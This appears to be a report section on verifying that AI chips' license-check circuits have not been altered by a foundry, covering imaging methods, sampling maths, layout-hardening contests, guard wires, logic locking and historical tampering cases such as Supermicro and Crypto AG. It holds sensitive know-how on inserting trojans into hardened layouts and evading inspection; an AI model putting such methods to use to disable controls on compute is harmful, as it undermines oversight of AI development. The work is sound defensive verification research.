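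Levi and Aeppli favor laminography, which works on flat samples, so nobody has to cut out a piece. Paul Scherrer Institute researchers used it to image a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometers. Avoiding cutting is an advantage for examining wiring, but the resolution is coarser than the record and the method is still slow. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, states that high-resolution X-ray methods lack the throughput for large-scale chip inspection and proposes speeding them up by exploiting a chip's regular, layered structure.

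Imaging is improving quickly, though. The US Department of Energy's *One Day's Work in an Hour* (2026) describes an X-ray microscope at Brookhaven National Laboratory that makes a three-dimensional image in about an hour, compared with a day for the previous system. Its resolution on a microelectronics sample was about 6 nanometers in two dimensions and just under 20 in three.

All of these instruments depend on large accelerators. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes an X-ray system for an ordinary laboratory, built inside a modified electron microscope at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The system imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometers of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours using the team's previous detector. Their analysis suggests that two hours would have been enough.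 The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometers, which is fine enough for the 160-nanometer wires in that old chip but not for the far smaller ones in an AI chip. The team also had to thin the sample to a few micrometers of circuitry, which destroyed this chip too.

Infrared imaging is cheaper and leaves the chip intact, with the inspector viewing the circuits from behind. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) estimates that a conventional scanning microscope needs from several hours to tens of days per square centimeter, depending on how closely it samples the surface. An H100 die would therefore take roughly one day to three months. But the light has a wavelength of at least 1 micrometer, so closer sampling cannot sharpen the image beyond a certain point. Halfacree, in *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*, notes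 that an infrared technique by the engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang for inspecting packaged chips is too coarse to check single cells.

| Method | Resolution | Published speed | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam SEM | 3.5 nm pixels | 1 cm² per layer in 3 hours | No |
| X-ray ptychography, Swiss record | 4 nm | A piece under 5 μm wide in 40 hours | No, the piece has to be cut out |
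| Laboratory X-ray system | 75–80 nm | 1,200 μm³ in 10 hours | No, it has to be thinned |
| Infrared from behind | Too coarse for single cells | 1 cm² in hours to tens of days | Yes |

Of these methods, only electron microscopy is both detailed and fast enough for AI chips. Infrared imaging could still supplement it. Inspectors could take a few chips apart, then use infrared images to check that the others at least have the same general circuit layout.

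### How many chips to take apart

Suppose a foundry has altered a share f of the chips in a large batch, and inspectors choose n of them at random. If a chip is altered, imaging exposes the change with probability p. Any one chip in the sample therefore gives the foundry away with probability fp, and fails to do so with probability 1 − fp. For the foundry to escape, all n chips have to fail. The chance of catching it is

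1 − (1 − fp)^n.

If 1 percent of the chips are altered, examining a sample of 300 with perfect imaging gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If imaging exposes only half of the altered chips it examines, the chance falls to 78 percent. If imaging cannot show the change at all, examining more chips does not help.

Let f be the fraction of chips the foundry altered and p the chance that examining an altered chip reveals the change. When fp is small, a 95 percent chance of detection requires examining about 3/(fp) chips. If examination always reveals the change, that is about 300 chips when the foundry altered 1 percent of them and 3,000 when it altered 0.1 percent. Imaging one layer of 300 AI chips would take a 91-beam microscope about ten months.

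If the foundry changes the masks, f is 1 for all the chips it prints from them. The formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a few chips are enough if p is reasonably high.

| Chance p that imaging exposes an altered chip | 300 chips, 1% of batch altered | 5 chips, whole batch altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Certain |
| 0.5 | 78% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 41% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

This supports the suggestion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors check a small number of random chips against the approved design. It also means money is better spent on imaging a few chips carefully than on examining more of them, because superficial examinations cannot show a mask change, however many chips are checked.

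As with the security blocks, repeated examinations help only if misses happen by chance, and a swap between identical-looking gates escapes notice on every chip. To allow for this, let q be the probability that the trojan is of a kind the images can show, and r the probability that one examination of an altered chip then finds it. The chance of detection is

q × [1 − (1 − fr)^n],

which can never exceed q. With q at 0.6, r at 0.5 and the whole batch altered, one chip gives 30 percent, five give 58 percent, and 300 give 60 percent. After the first few chips, inspectors would gain more by switching to another method, such as imaging the metal layers or looking for dopants, than by repeating the same one.

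A foundry worried about inspection could try to lower f by using a second set of masks for only some of the wafers. It would have to make the extra masks and let more people know the secret. The altered chips also have to reach the state that wants them. If they made up 1 percent of world production but all went to one country, a sample of any size from other countries' chips would contain none of them, while every chip sampled from that country's deliveries would be altered. Inspectors should therefore sample each destination separately, and they would need access to the chips of the state they suspect.

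### Measuring p, and choosing the sample

Nobody knows p for a trojan in the license check of an AI chip, but an authority could use the Bochum method to measure how well its inspectors perform. The authority would secretly alter the layout files it gave them and count how many of the differences they reported, so no factory would have to make an altered chip.

The 2023 team found 70 percent of the changes on the 28 nm chip, but that is an average over random changes, and a competent attacker would choose the ones that are hardest to see. The 2026 detector found all 24 replaced gates, but with so small a sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 12 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To measure detection reliably, the authority would have to hide many more changes, including swaps between the most similar gates, and report the results separately for each kind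 of change.

The formula also fails if the foundry or the owner can influence which chips the inspectors receive. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors pick chips by their unique identifiers and the data center's operator then hand them over. It suggests visits to storage sites soon after production as well as to data centers, often at short notice. An operator could still put a chosen chip's label on a clean one, so inspectors would need to confirm each chip's identity before taking it apart.

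*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop on secure processors, points out that a chip is normally identified using secrets stored in it, which no longer works after someone has dissolved half of the chip. An inspector who reports a trojan may then be unable to prove which chip it came from, and a dishonest inspector could invent one. The participants proposed registering every chip in advance, using a public source of random numbers to choose the sample, and carrying out the analysis in front of witnesses, as in some election recounts. They did not arrive at a complete procedure. A disputed finding is simpler to settle if the trojan is in the masks, because any other chip made from the same masks should show the same change in the same place, and the other side can take one apart to check.

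## Can a chip be designed so that a foundry cannot alter it unnoticed?

Inspectors can test or image a finished chip for alterations, but the designer can act before fabrication by preparing the layout file so that a trojan either does not fit or leaves a measurable trace.

Trippel, Shin and colleagues, in *ICAS*, present software that reads a layout file and measures how hard it would be to find room for a trojan, attach it to a critical signal and connect its parts:

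- **Trigger space** is the number and size of the gaps on the transistor layer.
- **Net blockage** is the share of the surface of security-critical wires that other wires or components already cover.
- **Route distance** is how far a new wire would have to run from a gap to an exposed critical wire.

The team measured more than 60 layouts of a processor, an AES circuit and a signal-processing circuit, hardened with defenses that other groups had published. Some defenses made no difference. Others gave the attacker more work but left tens to thousands of ways to insert a known trojan.

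### Filling the empty space

Cells typically cover 60 to 70 percent of the available sites on a chip layout, leaving gaps where a foundry could insert a trojan. Ordinary filler cells don't prevent this, because the foundry can delete them without affecting what the chip does. Designers have to fill the gaps with something whose removal would be detected, such as working logic that a tester can check.

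Designers cannot fill a layout completely, because they would not have enough room to route the wires. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) gives 95 percent as the highest feasible fill. The remaining 5 percent is plenty for A2, the capacitor trojan, which needs only 20 sites in a 45-nanometer process, compared with 1,444 for the digital version. A2 also works at any distance from its target, so if a designer fills only the area around a license circuit, an attacker can place the trojan elsewhere on the die.

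Another approach is to break large gaps into small ones. *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (Eslami, Johara and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds every run of at least 20 adjacent empty sites and moves a neighboring cell sideways into it. If that stops helping, the program moves cells up or down a row. It repeats this until no run of at least 20 is left. The paper reports negligible overhead in power, speed and area on 12 test circuits in a 45-nanometer process. *SALSy* (2023), an earlier method by some of the same researchers, was used in a manufactured chip, but it filled gaps with buffers, which increased the chip's power use.

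Eslami and colleagues argue that once the gaps are gone, it doesn't matter how much room is left for the trojan's wires. This is true only if the foundry leaves the existing cells where they are. They object that an attacker could reverse the layout changes made by a rival method, ASSURER, and reopen space, but an attacker could try the same against their own nudges.

### A contest on 7-nanometer layouts

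The best evidence on hardened layouts comes from a contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami et al., TCHES 2025). Fourteen blue teams registered, and four got through the qualifying round. Those four had 23 designers in total, who worked an estimated 3,240 hours, or about 140 each. The red team's three specialists worked about 360 hours each.

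The blue teams hardened layouts of six encryption and hashing circuits. The organizers used a freely available academic model of a 7-nanometer process, commercial design software and the rules a real customer would face. A hardened layout had to do the same job as the original at the required speed without breaking any manufacturing rules. Neither side could use filler cells or spare cells, because an attacker can easily remove them.

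The red team wrote 36 trojans, six for each circuit, to leak data, corrupt calculations or waste power. Each added less than 0.5 percent to the number of cells. The final score gave equal weight to security and design quality (power, timing and area), and lower scores were better for the defenders. For security, the organizers counted gaps of 20 or more sites and free tracks for wires, and then the red team tried to insert its trojans. An attempt scored 0 to 2 points if the trojan did not fit, 5 to 7 if it fit but broke manufacturing rules, and 25 to 27 if it fit without breaking any.

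All four teams shrank the chip's outline and shifted cells to break up gaps. Three added buffers, and one added locking gates, which work only with a secret key. The table shows how full the layouts became.

| Circuit | Cells | Original fill | Highest fill after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES128 | 263,618 | 67% | 90% |
| CAMELLIA | 10,101 | 84% | 93% |
| CAST | 24,450 | 53% | 88% |
| MISTY | 10,558 | 69% | 92% |
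| SEED | 17,334 | 77% | 92% |
| SHA256 | 9,708 | 71% | 95% |

Most of these layouts had little or no penalty in power, speed or area, partly because the organizers had left room for improvement in the originals. They took considerable effort, though. The automatic checks recorded about as many failures as valid submissions, and every team fixed rule violations by hand.

The red team made room for its trojans by removing buffers the circuit did not need, swapping oversized gates for smaller ones and, in its most aggressive mode, letting the software move existing cells. In that mode every trojan fitted into every hardened layout, although most of the resulting layouts broke rules and probably could not have been manufactured. The winning team had removed every gap of 20 sites from CAST, the emptiest of the original layouts, but the red team still inserted a data-leaking trojan there without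 breaking any manufacturing rule. Knechtel and colleagues conclude that this refutes earlier claims that trojans no longer fit once a layout is full enough.

After the contest, the red team improved its software and tried again on the top three teams' layouts, which gave 108 combinations of trojan and layout.

| | Contest software | Improved software |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted with no violations, automatically | 1 of 108 | 18 of 108 |
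| Inserted with no violations, after repairs by hand | About 45% | About 84% |

The second row depends on how many manufacturing-rule violations the red team judged, from trials, that it could repair. Its rule of thumb was to give up on layouts with more than 30. Each automatic attempt took tens of minutes. Half of the 18 clean insertions were in the winners' layouts, which had done best against the first attack but did worst against the second by this measure.

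The organizers helped the red team by telling it which registers held sensitive data and what the timing limits were. A state that had reviewed a license circuit as a party to an agreement would also know much of this. The contest tested only whether trojans could be fitted in. The red team did not design them to escape testing, and nobody manufactured the layouts. The contest therefore shows that a full layout does not stop a competent foundry from inserting a trojan, but not that the changes would have gone unnoticed. To fit its trojans, the red team often had to disturb other parts of the circuit, so an inspector comparing images of the chip with the original layout file would have more to find than if a few cells had been added in a gap.

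### Guard wires around the target

Targeted tamper-evident routing (T-TER) protects the wires that a trojan would have to reach and leaves the gaps as they are. The designer marks the critical signals, and software also marks the wires that feed them through the last two layers of gates. The software then surrounds the marked wires with guard wires, which do nothing while the chip is running. An attacker cannot attach anything to a critical wire without disturbing its guard wires.

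Trippel and colleagues considered three ways a foundry could get around the guard wires. If the foundry deletes a guard wire, a tester will find that current no longer flows through it. If the foundry moves the whole guard elsewhere, the electrical interference between it and the critical wire changes. The hardest change to detect is a small detour in the guard wire, just large enough to let a connection through.

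To find a detour, the tester sends an electrical pulse down the guard wire and times the reflection. The time a pulse takes to travel a wire of length L is

T = L√D / c,

where c is the speed of light and D depends on the insulation (3.9 for silicon dioxide). The smallest possible detour on the lowest wiring layers of the 45-nanometer process adds 0.28 micrometers. By this formula the pulse takes about 1.8 femtoseconds longer each way, or 3.7 for the round trip. The best laboratory instruments have an error of about 2.6 femtoseconds, so a tester has to repeat the measurement. The team calculated that 14 readings would be enough for 95 percent confidence on any layer, and 24 for 99 percent.

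In simulated layouts, the guard wires covered all of the exposed surface of the chosen signals in a processor, an AES circuit and a signal-processing circuit. Power and timing overheads were under 1 percent. The AES key wires were the hardest case, with more than 1,000 to guard. Guarding them made the wiring noticeably denser but had little effect on power or speed.

The detection results also come from simulations, of wires 100 micrometers long. The formula describes an ideal wire, whereas the thin wires on a real chip have enough resistance to blur the pulse. A tester also needs a way to reach the guard wires, through sensors on the chip or through external pins. Pins would be safer, because the foundry would also make the sensors and could tamper with them. Trippel and colleagues make this objection to R2D2, an earlier defense that detects the rapid switching that triggers A2. A foundry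 could disable R2D2's monitoring circuit undetected while inserting the trojan.

T-TER covers only trojans that add something to the chip, and it assumes the foundry must deliver on time, typically in about three months. The team accepts that an attacker with unlimited time could reconstruct the design, add a trojan and produce an entirely new layout.

### Hiding the design from the foundry

Logic locking keeps the foundry from knowing exactly what it is making. The designer adds gates that depend on a secret key, and the circuit works properly only with the right key. The design's owner writes the key into the chip after manufacture, as Bellemare describes. A foundry that does not understand the circuit will have trouble choosing where to connect a trojan.

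The best-known break is the SAT attack, named after the type of problem its software solves. The attacker needs the locked netlist and a working chip. The software finds an input for which different keys would give different outputs, and the attacker tries it on the working chip. The chip's output rules out some keys, and the attacker repeats this until all the remaining keys work. *Hardware Security*, an undated page from the New York University group behind the attack, reports that every proposed defense had been broken and that no general, cheap and provably secure one existed.

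Before the first production run, the foundry has no working chip to query. It may get one later, and could then change the masks for the next batch.

TroLLoc instead combines locking with a hardened layout. The extra gates take up space, and an attacker cannot simply delete them like filler because the circuit needs them. Eslami and colleagues object that TroLLoc needs tamper-proof memory for the key, which is hard to obtain and adds cost and complexity.

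The contest results offer some support for the idea. The team that used locking gates came third overall, but the improved attack left an average of 35 manufacturing-rule violations in that team's layouts, compared with 8 and 7 for the other two teams. Locking gates may have been harder to remove than buffers, but the team also routed wires on detours through the upper layers, which may explain part of the difference.

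Split manufacturing instead hides some of the wiring from the foundry. An advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, and a plant the designer trusts adds the rest. In the 45-nanometer process used for T-TER, wires are spaced 0.14 micrometers apart on the lowest layer and 4 micrometers apart on the top one, so an older plant could make the top layers. But moving only those layers to the trusted plant hides few connections, and moving more layers requires a more advanced plant.

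Attackers can guess many of the missing connections, because design software tends to place connected cells close together. Designers can respond by misplacing cells on purpose or sending more wires through the hidden layers, though this makes the chip somewhat slower and larger. Perez, who surveyed these attacks and defenses, considers split manufacturing and logic locking unsuitable for large-scale production at present, because they are impractical, insufficiently secure or both.

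Licensing creates a further problem for methods that rely on secrecy, because the parties may need to inspect the design. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, parties that do not trust the hardware's designer need to confirm that at least the security module matches its claimed design and that the design contains no backdoor. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, recommends open-source security modules for this reason. But if the state that hosts the foundry had both the open design and the locked layout, it could run the SAT attack without a working chip, because it could use the design to work out the right output for any input.

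### Checking the work of an untrusted chip

Cryptographers have a way to use a fast chip without trusting it. In *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016), an untrusted chip computes both a result and a proof that the result is correct. A slower chip from a trusted foundry checks the proof by sending random challenges, which a chip with a wrong result is almost certain to fail. Garg, in *Inspiring trust in outsourced integrated circuit fabrication*, treats this as another form of splitting production, in which a trusted but less advanced foundry makes a whole chip to use alongside the untrusted one.

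The scheme makes sense only if producing and checking the proof takes fewer resources than doing the whole computation on the trusted chip. Wahby and colleagues designed a system called Zebra that achieved this for one class of computations. Its guarantee is stronger than that of filling or guard wires because any wrong result would fail the check, regardless of where in the chip the trojan is or how it works.

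A chip with a disabled license check, however, still gives correct results, as its owner wants, so the proof would pass. The violation is that the chip produced those results without permission. An owner running unlicensed work could also ignore the checking chip.

The designer would not need a proof that the license's signatures had been checked correctly, because Petrie's signature circuit is small enough for a trusted older factory to make. Making the AI chip stop when the check fails is harder. The circuit that stops it is on the advanced die, where the foundry can bypass it, and such a proof would not prevent that. The chip from the trusted factory would have to control something the AI chip cannot run without, as in the flexHEG proposal.

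*Secure Outsourcing of Circuit Manufacturing* (Ateniese, Kiayias and colleagues, 2016) has a related goal, which is to stop a trojan from leaking secrets while the chip continues its ordinary work. It uses similar proofs, and also multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. The goal fits licensing poorly, because a license check that stores only a public key has little to leak, and an unlicensed chip should not continue its ordinary work.

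### Protecting a small circuit in a very large chip

Guard wires suit a license circuit best, because the designer can protect a few important signals without filling a die with billions of transistors. The obvious ones to guard are the signal that reports a valid license and the wires from each security block to the logic it controls. Guarding every wire in the block would be much harder, and Trippel and colleagues do not recommend their method for a circuit in which everything is critical.

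Hardening the block's own layout could supplement this. One of Petrie's blocks is about the size of the SHA256 circuit in the contest, which reached 95 percent fill. The four blue teams averaged 135 hours per team per circuit across the six circuits. That is little effort for a block that the designer will copy 10,000 times, although the surroundings of each copy would differ and might need separate work.

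Redundant blocks would also reduce the number of measurements needed. With one guard wire per block and 24 readings per wire, measuring every block would take 240,000 readings per chip. But if the foundry had disturbed the guards on half of the blocks, a tester who measured 20 blocks at random would miss all the altered ones only about once in a million tries, assuming each measurement was reliable. As with imaging, a few samples would be enough to check for a mask change. The laboratory would still need to connect its instruments to guard wires all over the die, which no one has shown how to do on a chip this large.

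Neither guard wires nor filling gaps protects against a foundry that changes a cell from the inside. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) describes a trojan payload built into an ordinary buffer, the same kind of cell that three of the contest teams used to fill their gaps. Swapped dopants and look-alike gates also leave the wiring unchanged. The designer can remove from the library the gates that Dorschel and colleagues found to look alike, but altered buffers and swapped dopants call for a trusted cell library and closer inspection.

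No published work demonstrates any of these defenses on a commercial AI accelerator. Eslami and colleagues and Knechtel and colleagues both note that commercial layout software has no built-in protection against trojans, so a chip company would have to add its own. The nearest research design is a small open-source graphics processor by Perez, meant partly to limit the effect of a possible trojan. Each of its computing units can have a separate power supply, so the user can switch off a suspect unit. The work produced a layout ready for manufacture, but its protection depends on the user wanting to stop the trojan, and a state running unlicensed chips would have no reason to use it.

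Chip companies have made more progress on openness. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla* reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to use Caliptra, a shared security module from the Open Compute Project. Outsiders can check an open design for backdoors before it goes to the foundry. If the companies publish the layout as well as the source code, inspectors can also take a finished chip apart and compare it with the layout.

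## Has any state been shown to plant hardware in this way?

No state has been publicly confirmed to have inserted a trojan at a foundry. States have secretly altered other people's equipment many times, but in the confirmed cases they did it by intercepting shipments, owning the manufacturer or setting up front companies. The best-known accusation of tampering inside a factory concerns server motherboards from the American company Supermicro. It remains unproven, and the alleged tampering was a part added to a circuit board, not a change inside a die.

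### What Bloomberg reported in 2018

On October 4, 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro's server motherboards during manufacturing at factories in China. According to *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (Meyer, 2018), the chips looked like signal conditioning couplers, an ordinary component, and let spies alter a server's operating system and control the server remotely. Security testers reportedly found the first ones while examining systems from Elemental, a video-compression company that Amazon was about to buy. Bloomberg wrote that Apple also found some in 2015.

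According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Bloomberg's sources thought almost 30 companies were affected. The Defense Department and the CIA had also bought Elemental servers, but Lawfare notes that Bloomberg's article did not suggest anyone had compromised those.

Bloomberg relied on interviews with 17 people, almost all anonymous. They included six current and former senior national security officials, two people inside Amazon's cloud division and three at Apple. Fortune (2018) reported that one of the few named sources, the hardware security expert Joe Fitzpatrick, later called the story implausible. Bloomberg published a picture of the alleged chip but did not produce an altered board.

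### The denials

Apple (2018) replied the same day that it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was under no gag order. It also disputed details, saying for example that about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not 7,000, had held data from its Topsy service. Apple's best guess was that Bloomberg's reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver on a single laboratory server and concluded that the infection was accidental.

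AWS's response, *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, states that Amazon commissioned only one outside security report on Elemental, that the report identified no modified chips, and that Bloomberg had never seen it.

The first government statements were more cautious. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* quotes the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying they had "no reason to doubt" the companies. That wording implies that they knew of nothing to contradict the denials, but not that they had examined any servers. Rob Joyce, a senior cybersecurity official at the National Security Agency (NSA), went further, saying he had looked for links to the claims and found none. AppleInsider reported that he asked anyone with first-hand knowledge to "hand us a board." FBI director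 Christopher Wray would neither confirm nor deny an investigation but warned senators to "be careful what you read."

All of these parties had reasons to deny the story even if it was true. The Register's *Forgotten that Chinese spy chip story* points out that intelligence services have a long record of misleading statements, that Apple and Amazon are skilled at carefully worded denials, and that Supermicro's business was at risk. Supermicro's shares had fallen by more than 40 percent within hours. But The Register also found the denials unusually categorical, and a company that lies to investors about something this serious risks legal trouble. Supermicro sent its denial to its customers and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

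In that letter, Supermicro (2018) asked customers to appreciate "the difficulty of proving that something did not happen." The company then hired an outside firm to look for malicious hardware. In December, Supermicro (2018) announced that the firm had tested a representative sample of motherboards and found "absolutely no evidence" of any. The sample included the type of board shown in Bloomberg's article, boards bought by companies the article named, and newer boards. Menn (2018) reports in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* that a person familiar with the work identified the firm as Nardello & Co.

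This is useful evidence, but outsiders cannot tell how strong it is. Supermicro paid for the investigation and did not publish the report, although it was willing to give customers some details on request (Fleishman, 2018, *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report*). The public letter does not give the number of boards tested. If spies had altered 1 percent of the boards, a random sample of 50 would include an altered one only about 40 percent of the time. Testing boards from the named companies improves those odds if the companies handed over the right ones.

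### The 2021 sequel

Bloomberg published a follow-up on February 12, 2021, citing 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials who said the US government had been examining Chinese exploitation of Supermicro products for much of a decade. Five of them described an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012 and monitored a small group of Supermicro workers. DCD, a trade publication on data centers, summarizes two further allegations, that in 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of its servers sending data to China and that Intel had a similar incident in 2014.

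Some of the sources were now named, but their knowledge of the chips was second-hand. Mike Quinn, a former executive at Cisco and Microsoft, told Bloomberg that Air Force officials had said in a briefing that chips were added to Supermicro boards in a way that would pass quality tests. Quinn did not claim to have seen a chip himself.

Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and said no government agency had ever contacted it about an investigation. It quoted a new statement in which the NSA stood by its 2018 comments and said it "cannot confirm" that the incident Bloomberg described ever occurred. Supermicro also acknowledged that an Intel employee had once raised a question it could not verify, and said it had since retired the update site mentioned in the article. So at least part of the 2021 account concerned software downloads, which would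 not require altering a motherboard.

The sequel divided experts. Hackett (2021) observes in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* that Bloomberg did not try to support its earlier claims about Apple and Amazon, and mentioned them only to say they had asked for a retraction. Matt Tait, a security researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, thought "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" was not enough to support such a large allegation in the face of such blunt denials.

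The cryptographer Bruce Schneier was more persuaded. In 2018 he had argued that a photograph of the chip would already have surfaced if the story were real, and that spies had easier ways to get into networking equipment. His *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* quotes that argument and adds, "I seem to have been wrong." He also knew independently of Bloomberg that the Defense Department took the threat seriously enough to fund research on defenses. But the department would have reason to fund such research whether or not anyone had altered a Supermicro board.

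Nobody has publicly produced an altered board in the eight years since the first article, and the public evidence still consists of what people say they saw or heard. Bloomberg has never retracted the article.

### Could the implant have worked?

Several hardware specialists tried to work out what such a chip could do. Most focused on the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software over a network. The controller has access to much of the server, so a spy who took it over could reach the main system too.

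Theodore Markettos finds the basic idea plausible in *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at the University of Cambridge. He noticed that Bloomberg's animation placed the chip in a spare position between the controller and the memory that seemed to hold the controller's firmware. A chip there could change a little of the data passing between them, enough to make the controller load other software from the network. The chip would not need to be very powerful, because the controller would do most of the processing.

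Adding it would still require the attackers to change both the board's design and the program for the machines that place its components. Markettos also acknowledged that the animation might have been only an artist's idea, and concluded that there were "few facts, and much supposition."

Others reached similar conclusions. In *Much Ado About Hardware Implants*, written for the security company NCC Group, Wood (2018) judged that the attack was technically possible, that outsiders could not tell whether it had happened, and that a spy had simpler options, such as altering the controller's firmware. Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, later built a proof-of-concept implant with similar capabilities. Hudson says in *Modchips of the State* that the implant shows such an attack is possible, but not how much of Bloomberg's story is true.

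ServeTheHome, a website that reviews servers, argues instead in *Investigating Implausible Bloomberg Supermicro Stories* that the attack would not have worked as Bloomberg described it, partly because companies such as Amazon and Apple do not let management controllers communicate with the outside world. The Register adds that both companies should have noticed unexpected traffic, and that the chip in the picture looks too small to hold everything the attack would need.

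These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Markettos and Hudson asked whether an implant of this kind could work at all, while ServeTheHome asked whether this particular one could work on these companies' networks. An implant that works in principle might still fail or get caught at a company that blocks and monitors its servers' traffic.

This evidence has little bearing on a license check inside a die. An added chip on the board can alter data travelling between components, but it cannot rewire circuits within the processor. It might threaten license enforcement in firmware if the AI chip loads that firmware from separate memory. But an AI chip would normally check the firmware's signature first, whereas Markettos found no sign that the controller on the Supermicro board did.

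### Equipment altered on its way to the target

The evidence for tampering after manufacture is much stronger. In 1984, NSA technicians X-rayed typewriters from the US embassy in Moscow and found Soviet listening devices hidden inside. According to a declassified NSA history, 16 machines had been altered, the first of which had been in use since 1976. The US had the machines as physical evidence, took them apart and later published an account.

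Documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 show the United States doing something similar. That December, Der Spiegel reported that the NSA diverted packages on their way to its targets and altered the equipment inside. It also published pages from an internal catalog of implants, some of them concealed in USB plugs. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 NSA document describing how staff opened shipments of network equipment, installed implants, resealed the boxes and sent them on. Photographs show people working on a Cisco box. The evidence is strong because the agency itself described these methods, although nobody has made any of the altered equipment public.

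Meyer contrasted this practice with the Supermicro allegation, noting that US intelligence preferred to intercept goods in transit but that China makes far more hardware. Interception suits a spy with a few known targets, because everyone else's equipment is left unaltered. It would be much less suitable for a state that wants to unlock thousands of AI chips, because its staff would have to alter each chip separately.

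### When the manufacturer is a front

In two other cases, intelligence services controlled the seller. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries from the Cold War onward. In February 2020, the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened the encryption in its products so they could read customers' messages. The reports drew on an internal CIA history. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed that Swiss intelligence had known about the arrangement since 1993.

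The change to Crypto AG's machines was in the design, so comparing a machine with its plans would not have revealed it. The case is therefore good evidence that a state can corrupt a supplier for decades, but not that a state has altered a chip without its designer's knowledge.

The pagers that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024 are the most dramatic confirmed case. Thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, blew up at almost the same time, and walkie-talkies blew up the next day. The explosions killed dozens and injured thousands. According to Reuters, the attackers had hidden explosive inside the battery packs and created fake online shops and product pages to make the batteries look genuine. Two months later, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

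The pager operation has some relevance to packaging plants, because it used a substituted part inside a product that otherwise worked normally. It also shows that a buyer's inspection can miss such a part. Reuters reported that Hezbollah scanned the pagers with airport security scanners to check for explosives before handing them out, and found nothing suspicious. But the operation differs from a chip trojan, because the attackers hid an explosive in a battery and did not have to understand or alter a chip's circuits.

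### Accusations about the chip itself

The closest thing to documentary evidence of chip tampering also comes from the Snowden papers. In September 2013, the New York Times, working with the Guardian and ProPublica, reported that the NSA had found ways into some commercial encryption chips, either by working with chipmakers to insert backdoors or by exploiting existing flaws. The report did not identify the chips or say which method the agency had used. If chipmakers did cooperate, they most likely altered the design. The documents therefore do not confirm a foundry trojan, although they show that the agency wanted chip-level access.

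A separate dispute began in 2012, when Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods published *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*. They had examined a ProASIC3, an FPGA that the American company Actel sold to military and commercial customers. They measured tiny changes in the chip's power use as they sent it commands, which let them find undocumented functions and recover a key that unlocked them. Anyone with the key could bypass some of the chip's protections and read or change its configuration.

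Early accounts online blamed China, but the researchers had no evidence of Chinese involvement and thought the manufacturer had put the functions there itself. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied that the chip had any feature designed to defeat its customers' security. It described the access as an internal test facility and said it was disabled in chips shipped to customers. Robert Graham, a security researcher, argued that the functions were probably leftover debugging features, which are common in chips.

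Skorobogatov and Woods had shown that the access existed, and the dispute was about why it was there. Any inspector faces this problem, because the same circuit could be a factory convenience, a mistake or a deliberate backdoor. Comparing the chip with its layout file could help show whether the foundry added the circuit, but not which person or government was responsible.

In September 2007, Syrian radar apparently failed to warn of an Israeli air strike. The following year, IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported speculation that someone had built a remote "kill switch" into the radar's commercial microprocessors. It quoted an anonymous defense contractor who said a European chipmaker had made processors with such a switch. Nobody has publicly shown one of these processors, and an electronic attack on the radar from outside would also explain the failure.

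### China's accusation against Nvidia's H20

The most recent accusation concerns the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely. A few weeks before the summons, the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on selling the H20 to China.

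Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. In a company blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's processors had no kill switches or spyware and should not have any, because hackers and hostile governments would find a way to use them. The regulator published no circuit, firmware or test result to support its suspicion.

The accusation is weaker than the Actel finding because there is very little public evidence for it, whereas researchers demonstrated undocumented access in the Actel case. The regulator also suspected that an American designer had added the functions, perhaps for its own government, and not that the foundry had changed Nvidia's design without Nvidia's knowledge.

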